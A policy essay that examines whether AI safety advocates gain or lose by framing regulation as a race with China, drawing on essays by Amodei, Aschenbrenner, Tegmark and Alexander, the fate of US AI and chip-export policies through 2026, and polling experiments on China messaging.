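But listeners trust some speakers more than others. They can discount Zuckerberg's warnings about China because he tends to give them when somebody wants to regulate his company. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone has no such motive, so he is more convincing when he says that America must stay ahead. His saying so also leaves one fewer person who might question the race. Either effect could give such advocates more influence than their numbers suggest, though neither is easy to measure.

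The advocate's prominence also matters. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry cited Amodei's September 2026 essay as proof of American ambitions two days after he published it on his personal website. A policy memo from a small nonprofit is unlikely to draw the same response.

The defenders can fairly reply that if safety advocates refuse to discuss China, officials will hear about it mainly from people who want fewer rules. But advocates can discuss China without endorsing the race. Axios reported that before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to the administration about a "dual mandate" of winning the AI race and dealing with critical security challenges. An advocate could help Banks with the security challenges without agreeing with him about the race.

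### Buying time with a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of the leadership claim in "Situational Awareness". He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and then improve so quickly that there would be very little time to solve alignment. He argued that if a Chinese project were only a couple of months behind, American developers couldn't stop when something went wrong without risking their lead, whereas a lead of a year or two would let them use some of that time to work on safety. He therefore wanted AI companies to protect their secrets far better, and he expected the government to end up running the project. He thought China might accept a deal once it could see that it was losing.

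Amodei described a similar strategy in "Machines of Loving Grace", an October 2024 essay mostly about AI's benefits. An "entente" of democracies would seek a clear, even if temporary, advantage in AI. It would build quickly, secure its supply chain and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the technology's other benefits with countries that supported it. Eventually even its adversaries would do better to accept the offer than to keep competing. In the essay, the lead is meant mainly to protect democracy and less to buy time for safety research. Anthropic made much the same case in 2026, when it wrote that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task was to "avoid squandering our advantage".

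Max Tegmark is an MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, his reply to Amodei, he argued that nobody knew how to control AGI, so whoever built it first, whether China or a coalition of democracies, would lose control of it, and everyone would lose the race. He wanted governments to impose safety standards on their own companies out of self-interest and to keep developing AI tools that people can control.

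Aschenbrenner also considered alignment unsolved, and he wanted the lead to provide time to solve it. Tegmark's objection is therefore decisive only if the leader would not stop in time. The Armstrong model simply assumes that a leader would use its lead carefully.

There are reasons to doubt that companies or governments would use a lead over China to work on safety. A chief executive who slowed down to do so would risk losing customers, and an official would have to explain to voters why he had let China catch up. The lead also tends to look too small to give up. A Commerce Department analysis that Axios reported in May 2026 put DeepSeek's leading model only about eight months behind the American frontier. Anyone who proposed using six of those months for safety would be told that a two-month lead was too small.

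Timing makes this worse. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about alignment from such weak models. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, extra time is most valuable late in the race, when a government that believes in the race will be least willing to slow down.

Amodei can point to some evidence that a leader will make sacrifices. He writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. That is the company's own account, and it concerns a lead over other American companies. Fear of losing to China might make such sacrifices harder.

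The large lead that Aschenbrenner sees as a cushion could also provoke China to act while it still can. Stefan Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) cites a warning from the research firm FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to AGI.

Scott Alexander dismisses the related argument that the US should sell China chips to keep America's lead modest and avoid alarming Beijing. "This is too 4D chess for me," he writes on Astral Codex Ten, and he points out that anyone who believes it can't also oppose safety rules on the grounds that they might shrink the lead. He is right about the inconsistency, but the danger Bauschard describes remains.

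Defenders also see the lead as leverage for negotiating with China. In May 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent said that the United States could set up an AI safety protocol with China only because the United States was ahead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) agree that pressure can help, and they want Washington to be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a mutual deal. But they think China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. A lead could therefore help persuade China to negotiate, but the United States would have to be willing to give up some of that lead to offer terms China would accept.

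### Amodei's calls for a slower pace

Amodei's 2026 essays are the most prominent attempt to combine a slowdown with a leadership claim. In the September essay he proposes three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order. First, AI companies would let outside evaluators work in-house with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

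The plan can go only so far without China's cooperation. According to Bauschard, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as the lead American companies have over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed down more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead, take the risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and give China the means to dominate democracies militarily. Stan reports that Amodei also asks Washington in the essay not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centers abroad.

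These demands are more compatible than they first appear. If democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead, keeping chips from China allows a longer slowdown by extending that lead. This is probably the best argument anyone has given for combining calls to deny China chips with calls for safety. It fails if the controls do more to reduce China's willingness to coordinate than to lengthen the lead, because of the plan's measures, only coordination could allow a slowdown longer than the lead.

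Bauschard also objects that "lead" has no clear meaning. China might have better factory robots while America has a model that solves harder mathematics problems, and we couldn't predict from either advantage who would win a war. He also finds it odd that Amodei worries about AI escaping human control but assumes that Chinese AI would remain an obedient weapon. Amodei does mention the alignment risks that Chinese projects would run, but he needs to explain why a government that might lose control of its AI could dominate anyone.

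In November Amodei was more explicit about what he would not support, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He restated the international step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and welcomed the new US-China hotline for AI incidents. The legislation he outlined would cover risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and the general pace of frontier development. These measures would be worth considering even if China had no AI industry.

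Amodei's hawkish passages on China don't seem to have protected him from hawkish critics. Within days of the September essay, UnHerd ran Leavy (2026), *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. After Amodei told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China", Shultz (2026), *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, attacked him from the other side for stirring up an AI cold war. In the conservative National Review, Terry (2026), *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that his November proposals had met with a chilly reception outside Anthropic. We can't tell from a few articles how he would have fared without the China passages, but the articles do suggest that a hawkish position on chips doesn't stop critics from calling a slowdown a concession to China, which is roughly what Leicht would have expected.

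### What safety rules cost

Alexander's reassurance claim avoids most of these difficulties because he defends much smaller measures, which he expects to add about 2% to costs. He also considers the possibility that he is badly wrong, and that there will be ten rules that each add 10%. Compounded, those costs would cut America's tenfold advantage in computing power to a little under fourfold, and Alexander accepts that a loss of that size could decide a close race. But he thinks legal sales of advanced chips would do more damage, and he wonders why people such as Sacks, who oppose safety rules because of China, support those sales.

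Alexander adds that China is concentrating on a part of the race that these safety rules don't affect. He divides AI into computing power, models and applications, and thinks China plans to stay a year or two behind on models while it puts AI into factories, robots and weapons faster than America does. Safety rules apply to a few companies that train the largest models. A law such as Colorado's, which makes schools, hospitals and employers check their AI for discrimination every year, is more likely to slow applications, and he thinks it is a better target for people who worry about China.

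Rohit Krishnan's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* accepts most of these points but disputes the conclusion. Krishnan thinks Alexander counts the evaluators' salaries but not how much they slow down everyone else. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but it slows the rest of the company by much more than that. Krishnan concedes that the lawyers presumably prevent enough trouble to be worth it. He also suspects that the young stars AI companies want to hire would rather avoid compliance work. A commenter who knows many AI researchers replied that most of them want to build AGI with some care, and that many have moved to Anthropic.

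Friction is hard to compare with computing power because its effect is lost time. Suppose safety rules slowed American work by a tenth. The United States would then lose a little over a month of progress each year, which would use up a lead of 18 months in about 15 years and a lead of eight months in between six and seven years. These figures are crude, but they suggest that Krishnan's objection is serious only if the friction is much worse or the race is very close.

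Krishnan also distrusts the claim that China doesn't believe in superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said he believes in it, and the Chinese government has often moved money quickly into whatever it considered strategic. The claim could therefore soon stop being true. Krishnan doesn't ask what might change Beijing's mind, but one obvious possibility is American officials and executives repeatedly announcing that superintelligence will decide the future.

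His remaining worry is that rules accumulate. Financial regulation grew after 2008 and aviation security grew after the September 11 attacks, and neither shrank back. Alexander draws the opposite lesson from September 11. He argues that governments overreact after a disaster, so an inexpensive rule that prevents a disaster could spare the industry much heavier regulation.

Krishnan shows how much depends on assumptions by taking five uncertainties, such as how quickly AI improves and how hard alignment is, and giving each four possible values. Safety rules help America in some of the resulting 1,024 possible futures and hurt it in others. He had Claude assign the probabilities and doesn't claim they are accurate. The two men disagree less than their titles suggest, since Krishnan thinks that most of the rules under discussion don't yet do the harm he fears and that chip embargoes are probably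 good.

Reassurance has drawbacks that neither Alexander nor Amodei discusses. Alexander concedes that if rules ever slow American AI substantially while China has enough chips, "the threat of Chinese ascendancy" will be a relevant objection. Amodei's slowdown would meet the first of those conditions. Alexander's post begins by accepting the race for the sake of argument, but it goes further than reassurance requires by recommending safety advocates as allies in the race. He assures opponents of regulation that safety advocates "actually want to win the race with China", and mentions a report that effective altruists were behind some of the strongest bills to preserve American AI supremacy.

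### Using China only to slow things down

Some advocates accept that talk about China can speed up an AI race and try to limit the damage by choosing where to use it. One participant in an online discussion among effective altruists suggested using it only for particular measures, such as chip location verification. Advocates could argue for that measure without promising victory over China, by pointing out that AI chips are a strategic technology, that people are breaking American rules on exporting them, and that the government should be able to enforce its laws.

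Location verification lets an advanced chip report where it is. The government could then notice that a chip sold to a company in Malaysia had turned up in China. Alexander points out that it would also help inspectors check that nobody was secretly training a large model during an international pause. Advocates can therefore sincerely support it for both reasons. They can also support protecting model weights from theft, because a stolen model can spread to people with no interest in safety.

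Advocates can't choose the words politicians use, however. At the June 2025 House hearing, a member who had introduced a bill to require location verification described DeepSeek's model as "a weapon for authoritarian control" and said that export controls must match the "cunning of the threat," according to the transcript published by the U.S. Congress. This language is much more hostile than a call to respect export law. Listeners would have heard more about an enemy than about verification, even though the wording doesn't change what the bill would do to chips.

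Such measures could also speed up the leading developers. Alexander himself opposes chip sales to China on the grounds that every chip sent there is one that Americans can't use. If so, stopping smugglers slows Chinese companies and leaves more chips for American ones. The overall effect on safety depends on whether the American companies use their larger lead to take more care.

The position works better as a test for choosing measures than as a guarantee of their effects. Advocates could ask whether they would still want a measure if the United States and China both had to accept it. Location verification passes this test because inspectors would need to know where chips were in either country. A subsidy for American data centers fails, even if it is easy to promote as a way to beat China.

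## What became of policies promoted as ways to beat China

Several policies promoted as ways to beat China have failed since 2024. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, sees the argument as more effective in Washington than that record suggests. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," she told Transformer. If she is right, safety advocates have a strong reason to mention China, but their opponents do so too.

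| Policy | China argument for it | China argument against it | Outcome by early December 2026 | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California's safety-testing bill (2024) | Little | It would let China take the lead | The governor vetoed it | Industry lobbying; objections to its design |
| Federal moratorium on state AI laws (2025) | State rules slow America down | Little | The Senate removed it; Trump issued an order against state laws instead | Worries about children, artists and states' powers |
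| AI Action Plan (2025) | America must dominate AI | Little | The White House adopted it | A new president; lobbying by companies |
| Keeping the AI Safety Institute (2025) | Losing its staff would hurt American leadership | Little | It survived under another name | Officials wanted someone to test Chinese models |
| GAIN AI Act (2025) | American buyers should get chips before Chinese ones | It would weaken American chipmakers | Congress dropped it | Nvidia's lobbying; White House support for Nvidia |
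| Three chip bills (2026) | They keep chips and tools from China | They would hand the market to Chinese chipmakers | Leaders agreed to put them in the defense bill, which had not passed | The Nvidia scandal |
| Government review of new models (2026) | Little | New guardrails could cost America its lead | Voluntary, for up to 30 days | Mythos; public anger |

### State laws

In the fight over SB 1047, the China argument came mainly from the bill's opponents, such as Andreessen Horowitz through its website. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen had written in an earlier essay against AI safety regulation in general that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Supporters talked mostly about catastrophes, such as an attack on the power grid or a weapon that could kill many people. The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

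Newsom didn't mention China in his veto message. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although a smaller one might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was being used in a risky setting. His real reasons may have been different. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did several California Democrats in Congress, and the AI industry matters a great deal to the state's economy.

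A year later Newsom signed SB 53, the law that Scott Alexander defends. Opponents of regulation could cite China in both years, but the second bill required much less of companies. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and let the state sue them over serious harm. SB 53 mostly requires them to publish their safety plans and report dangerous incidents. Newsom had also received advice between the two bills from a panel of experts he had appointed. The comparison suggests that the burden of a bill mattered more to him than arguments about China.

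Opponents of state regulation then turned to Congress, where in May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition for receiving federal broadband money. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran television and Facebook advertisements that year about the race with China. The group's chief executive warned, according to Transformer, that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead."

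On July 1 the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz voted for removal after a last-minute compromise collapsed. Still, the China argument failed in a Republican Senate despite support from the White House, a committee chairman and several of the world's richest companies. Its opponents had other concerns and didn't need a rival argument about China. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was worried about children online and musicians whose voices AI can copy. Republican governors, and attorneys general of both parties, wanted to keep their powers.

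Supporters tried to attach a similar measure to the annual defense bill that autumn and failed again. In December 2025 Trump instead issued an executive order, arguing that American companies had to be free of burdensome state rules to win a race with the country's adversaries. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and put some states' broadband funding at risk. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so officials also pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon bills on AI safety and transparency, according to Platformer's May 2026 column *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The columnist thought Congress had by then become even less likely to pass a moratorium.

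Congress twice declined to pass a moratorium on state AI laws, which counts against critics' fear that talk of a race with China makes deregulation irresistible. It also counts against some advocates' belief that Republicans listen only to arguments about security and competition, since many Republicans opposed the moratorium to protect children and the powers of the states.

### The Action Plan and the Safety Institute

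The AI Action Plan of July 2025 was titled "Winning the Race". Much of it was what AI companies had asked for: fewer regulations, faster permits for data centers, more government purchases of AI and pressure on states not to regulate. But it also recommended research into how models work internally and how to control them. It recommended that the government test advanced models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and explore ways to verify where chips are located.

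Safety advocates had wanted these measures for years. Anthropic, for instance, had asked the government to build the capacity to assess any powerful model quickly. Yet the White House had received more than 10,000 public comments on the plan, and an official worried about terrorists could support most of the safety measures without being persuaded by Anthropic. The measures were also easy to accept because none of them obliged an AI company to test a model or delay its release.

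The AI Safety Institute, the government office that evaluated models, had a similar fate. In early 2025 Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that dismissing its staff would hurt American leadership in AI. The institute survived, but in June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained, as quoted in Platformer, that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. Lutnick already saw security language as a cover for other aims, so advocates may not be able to rely on it to get their proposals past hostile officials.

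His department also made competition with China part of the center's job, although the office was created to make AI safer. The department told the center to evaluate foreign AI, and within months the center published an unflattering assessment of DeepSeek's models.

This trade-off may have been worthwhile if arguments like Carson's helped save the center. It was there to review new models when Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to show them to the government early. But the administration wanted Chinese models tested, so it had its own reason to keep people who could test them.

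### From denying chips to selling them

Biden's officials tried to beat China by withholding chips. Trump's first AI advisers had the same goal, but they wanted to sell more American technology abroad. Transformer traces the reversal to a disagreement about AGI. If the first country to reach AGI wins permanently, every advanced chip sold to China brings a rival closer to winning. Officials who don't expect AGI soon can define victory as market share, with most of the world using the "American stack" of chips, models and cloud services. Selling a chip to a Chinese company then helps the US win, because the company has less reason to buy from a Chinese chipmaker.

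The administration didn't follow this theory consistently. In April 2025 it restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. That summer it allowed the sales in return for a share of the revenue, and in December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) contrasts this loosening with efforts by both parties in Congress to tighten the rules.

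According to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that an export ban would surrender the Chinese market to local products that can now do much of what Nvidia's chips do. But that claim also weakens the case for selling. If Chinese chips are nearly as good, a ban does China less harm than the hawks think, but selling to China also creates less dependence on America than David Sacks hoped. The argument for selling works best if Chinese chips are bad enough that customers prefer Nvidia's but good enough that they could manage without Nvidia's.

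A promise to beat China therefore commits a politician to almost nothing on chip policy. If a safety advocate persuades a senator to support export controls because America must stay ahead, Sacks can use the same premise to argue for selling the chips. He would have more trouble doing that with a different premise, such as that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so nobody should get the computing power to build one quickly. But that premise would have constrained Trump's advisers only if they had believed it.

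The language did give people a way to accuse the administration of breaking its word. Senate Democrats did so in September 2026, when Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim held a news conference while Trump was meeting Xi. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes the event as an effort to pressure the president. In November, Derek Scissors and Audrye Wong of the conservative American Enterprise Institute made a similar complaint in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (2026), writing that Washington can't claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China exploits.

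This kind of embarrassment is a weak constraint. The administration allowed the H200 sales despite years of warnings from hawks in its own party. The Commerce Department did not restrict Chinese companies' use of rented chips until November 16, 2026, four days after Huang resigned in a spy scandal.

### The chip bills

In 2025, the chip bill many safety advocates cared about most was the GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks sponsored and Americans for Responsible Innovation supported. It would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. It is hard to imagine both countries agreeing to this, since the purpose was to give American companies more chips, and those companies would have used many of them to build AI faster. This made the bill riskier for safety than one that only tracked chips.

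The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the defense bill, but Congress dropped it before the final vote. Faisal (2026) recounts in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia had lobbied against the act with White House backing. Banks later told Huang that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it. Each side had claimed its approach would keep America ahead.

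The Chip Security Act, the location verification bill introduced in May 2025, would let companies show where their chips are through data center inspections, written statements or signals from the chips themselves. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays this from MIT Technology Review. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

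In July 2026, reports appeared that the Senate would add this bill and two others to the next defense bill. The AI Overwatch Act, which Banks also championed, would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and Japan, after giving those countries 150 days to adopt similar rules. Nvidia and its competitor AMD spent September lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026).

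Huang resigned on November 12 after reports of a romantic relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner in Singapore that the US government suspects of helping China get restricted chips. American authorities suspect the woman of spying for China, which Beijing denies. On the day Huang resigned, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a consensus was developing in Congress on limiting chip exports, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Nvidia reinstated Huang eleven days later, but lawmakers from both parties kept up the pressure, and Talking Points Memo wrote that a bill might get a veto-proof majority.

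Some conservatives still objected. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt urged Congress to protect American technology without harming the chip industry. But on December 3 Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to put all three bills in the defense package. According to Faisal, his was the last approval the leaders needed.

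Scott endorsed the bills shortly before opening a televised hearing with Huang on "Protecting America's AI Advantage". He said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said the company had obeyed the rules. Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, was more interested in how Huang had put national security at risk for profit and why the government had let him (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

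The scandal can't be the whole explanation, because the Senate was preparing to include the bills four months before the scandal broke. But the GAIN AI Act had got at least that far in 2025 and still failed. The scandal probably helped most at the final stage, where lobbyists had beaten the earlier bill. It gave Republicans who might have deferred to Trump a reason not to, and made it much harder for Nvidia to ask for favors. Talk of a race with China may have contributed indirectly, because Congress would have cared far less about a chip executive's private life if it hadn't already decided that his chips were strategic.

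The defense bill also helped the chip measures' chances. Darrell West of Brookings said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the bill because he wants the military spending. In the same report, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass as high as 65%, and expected some dealmaking with the White House.

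If the bills pass, safety groups that backed them will have won laws with real force. But Faisal quotes Warren summarizing the three bills as saying that America should not send China chips or chipmaking equipment, and should tag every chip that leaves the country. None of those measures makes American developers more careful. If the leadership claim is right, the laws could still help by giving developers more time, but Congress hasn't told them how to use that time.

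### The turn towards testing

Until the spring of 2026, the Trump administration was dismissive of people who wanted the government to check AI models for danger. Platformer quotes Sacks as speaking of a "doomer industrial complex" and a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". *Regulatory capture* means an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks was suggesting that companies such as Anthropic frighten officials into adopting rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

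The charge that AI companies seek regulation to hurt their competitors fits the actual proposals poorly, although companies do sometimes use regulation this way and it is reasonable to be suspicious when the market leader asks for it. SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which would have exempted nearly all small companies. Anthropic also opposed chip sales to China that Sacks favored and Nvidia profited from, so the industry did not agree on the rules it wanted. The charge is politically useful partly because a company can't rebut it by talking about China, since a hawkish company may still be trying to hurt its competitors.

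After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, the White House opposed the company's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120, partly for security reasons. The National Security Agency began using the model to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products. Within weeks, the administration was discussing a formal review of new models before release, an idea its officials had mocked when it was Biden's.

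Trump signed an executive order on June 2 that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) treats the order as a sharp change of direction. But the reviews are voluntary, and officials can't block a release (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The White House finished a framework for the tests in August but still hadn't published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

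Mythos explains the timing of the executive order better than talk about China does. Politicians had been calling AI a race since 2017, so that talk can't by itself explain why the White House changed its mind in the spring of 2026. The order's contents also fit the Mythos explanation. According to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), the order strengthens cybersecurity, sets up the voluntary reviews and gives priority to prosecuting cybercrime. Platformer's columnist also credits Mythos. He discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but the dates and the text of the order don't depend on his judgment.

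Public anger is harder to rule out. The same column describes a backlash against data centers that was setting the administration at odds with its own voters. An order about hacking doesn't address that complaint, so the anger probably didn't determine what Trump signed. It may have made signing easier by making it less politically risky to annoy AI companies. Sacks had also left his post as AI czar not long before, which removed an obstacle. A new model, the backlash and Sacks's departure all came within a few months, so no one can say how much each contributed.

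Officials were thinking partly about China, since foreign governments would presumably soon have models as capable as Mythos and could use them against American power stations and banks. But this is a reason to find and fix the flaws first, which is security framing and doesn't depend on winning a race. The leadership claim seems to have discouraged guardrails, since Trump was still reluctant in September to add any that might make America lose its lead.

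Safety advocates probably contributed most before Mythos alarmed Trump's officials. They had spent years arguing that governments should test powerful models before release, and Biden's administration had tried it. Trump's officials therefore already had a proposal and an office that could carry it out. Advocates could have achieved this with any argument that got the office built, even one that didn't mention China.

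Platformer notes fears that the administration could use security testing to withhold approval from models it considers "woke" or to extract favors. The government was already trying to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, despite CEO Dario Amodei's hawkish views on China, because the company wouldn't let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose.

Congress has been cautious as well. In October a bipartisan group of senators proposed that the Pentagon set new reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The accompanying guidance would be voluntary. So far the US government has been much more willing to regulate who may buy American chips than how American companies build AI.

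### China in the midterm campaigns

Leading the Future made the most direct appeal to rivalry with China in the 2026 campaigns. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched the political fund in August 2025. It raised more than $100 million to help elect candidates who shared its pro-AI views and to fight policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority", as quoted by Transformer. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. The fund's leaders said such laws would give China an opportunity.

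An advertisement from a group connected with the fund made a different argument to voters, attacking Bores over his earlier work at Palantir and the company's contracts with immigration authorities. Its funders evidently thought Democratic voters in Manhattan cared more about immigration than about losing an AI race.

On the safety side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that Carson helped to found. The group's goals included transparency rules for AI companies and chip controls to keep America ahead of its authoritarian rivals. A donor could therefore have given to either side believing the money would help beat China.

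Industry groups also used China to answer the backlash against data centers. Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, claimed that Chinese propagandists were trying to persuade Americans to stop building them, and that politicians like Bernie Sanders were "walking right into it". Telling people worried about their electricity bills that they have fallen for foreign propaganda is a risky way to win them over. Platformer's columnist thought the administration's own pitch, which he summarized as "get rich and beat China," had appealed to few people besides venture capitalists. That is one writer's impression, and an election result couldn't confirm it because people vote on many issues at once.

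### Too few cases and too many causes

Seven policies are a small sample, and they are not independent. Trump's victory in 2024 affected six of them. Lobbyists tried to put both the moratorium and the GAIN AI Act into the same defense bill, and many of the same people worked on several of the others. The sample also includes only policies famous enough for journalists to follow, so it would miss a minor safety measure that Congress adopted quietly because someone mentioned China.

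Nobody knows what different language would have achieved. No one ran a campaign for SB 1047 that presented safety testing as a way to beat China, or promoted the GAIN AI Act as a way to buy time for alignment research. The best comparisons are between similar bills, such as SB 1047 and SB 53, or the GAIN AI Act and the chip bills of 2026. In both pairs, the talk about China stayed much the same while something else changed. In California it was the burden on companies, and in Washington it was the scandal. These comparisons are good evidence that other things can decide a bill's fate, but they can't show how much the language mattered, because it hardly varied.

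The reasons people give in public are also a poor guide to their private ones. By December 2026, Scott would have given much the same speech about slamming the door whether he was afraid of China, angry at Nvidia or unwilling to defend Nvidia on television.

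## What polls and message experiments show

An experiment can vary the language and keep everything else the same, which isn't possible when studying the history of a bill. The first step in the critics' argument, that advocates' words change beliefs, should therefore be the easiest to test. Few people have tested it, and nearly all of them have done so on voters.

### A call to stay ahead of China

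In the most direct test, Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults through the polling firm YouGov from June 6 to 14, 2018. They worked with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and registered their analysis in advance, which limits how freely researchers can search the data for striking results.

Everyone in the experiment first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. The control group went straight on to the questions. Everyone else read one of three short news articles:

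- The nationalist article said that the US should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- The arms-race article warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The common-humanity article gave the same warning, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said how much they agreed with two statements. The first was that the US should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that the US should work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

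Neither the nationalist article nor the one quoting Hawking had a detectable effect on either answer. Zhang and Dafoe report that the article quoting Musk reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. They write in their summary that it "slightly decreases" support, so the 27% probably describes a modest shift along the answer scale rather than a quarter of readers changing sides.

This is mildly good news for advocates who talk about staying ahead, since their kind of message didn't turn people against cooperation. But the control group had also just read about an arms race, so the experiment couldn't detect whether that news by itself makes people want more military AI. Zhang and Dafoe measured how much a call to win changes people's views once they believe a race is under way. That is close to the situation in Washington, where the defenders say one more voice adds little.

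The Musk result is also uncertain. Musk and Hawking warned of the same danger, but only Musk's warning seemed to have an effect. Perhaps people trusted him more, or it was luck. With three articles and two statements, there were six comparisons. Even if none of the articles had any effect, six tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one apparent effect about a quarter of the time.

The correlation between the two ratings was only -0.05, so whether someone wanted more military AI barely predicted whether they wanted to cooperate with China. A voter can sincerely support both, even though the military spending makes cooperation harder. Readers of the Musk article were more likely to treat the two as alternatives. In the chapter on this experiment, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, Zhang and Dafoe conclude that anyone who warns about an arms race has to explain the trade-off,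 because people don't see it unprompted.

All this was more than four years before ChatGPT, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment since. An exact repeat would be difficult because a quotation from Musk would no longer have the same effect now that he has founded an AI company and worked for Trump. Short messages can still change opinions about AI, so if a call to beat China has no effect, fixed opinions aren't the reason. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed some of their 2,142 American respondents positive messages about what AI does for the environment, and those people became less supportive of regulating it.

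### Two polls in which a rival changed the answer

The best evidence for the critics comes from *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024), a poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project. The poll asked Americans whether they preferred policies that limit the rapid development of AI or policies that allow it. It then asked about the possibility of China becoming the world leader in AI, and repeated the first question. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33%, while support for limits fell from 66% to 50%, cutting the lead for limits from 47 points to 17.

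The pollsters had no control group that answered twice without hearing about China. People who are asked the same question again right after hearing a reason to change their answer may guess that the pollster expects them to change it. The answers also came within minutes of the prompt, and nobody checked whether the change lasted a week. Still, 14 points is a large change for a few questions to produce. America's New Majority Project itself concludes only that the Chinese threat can "soften support for restrictions" while rapid development remains a minority position.

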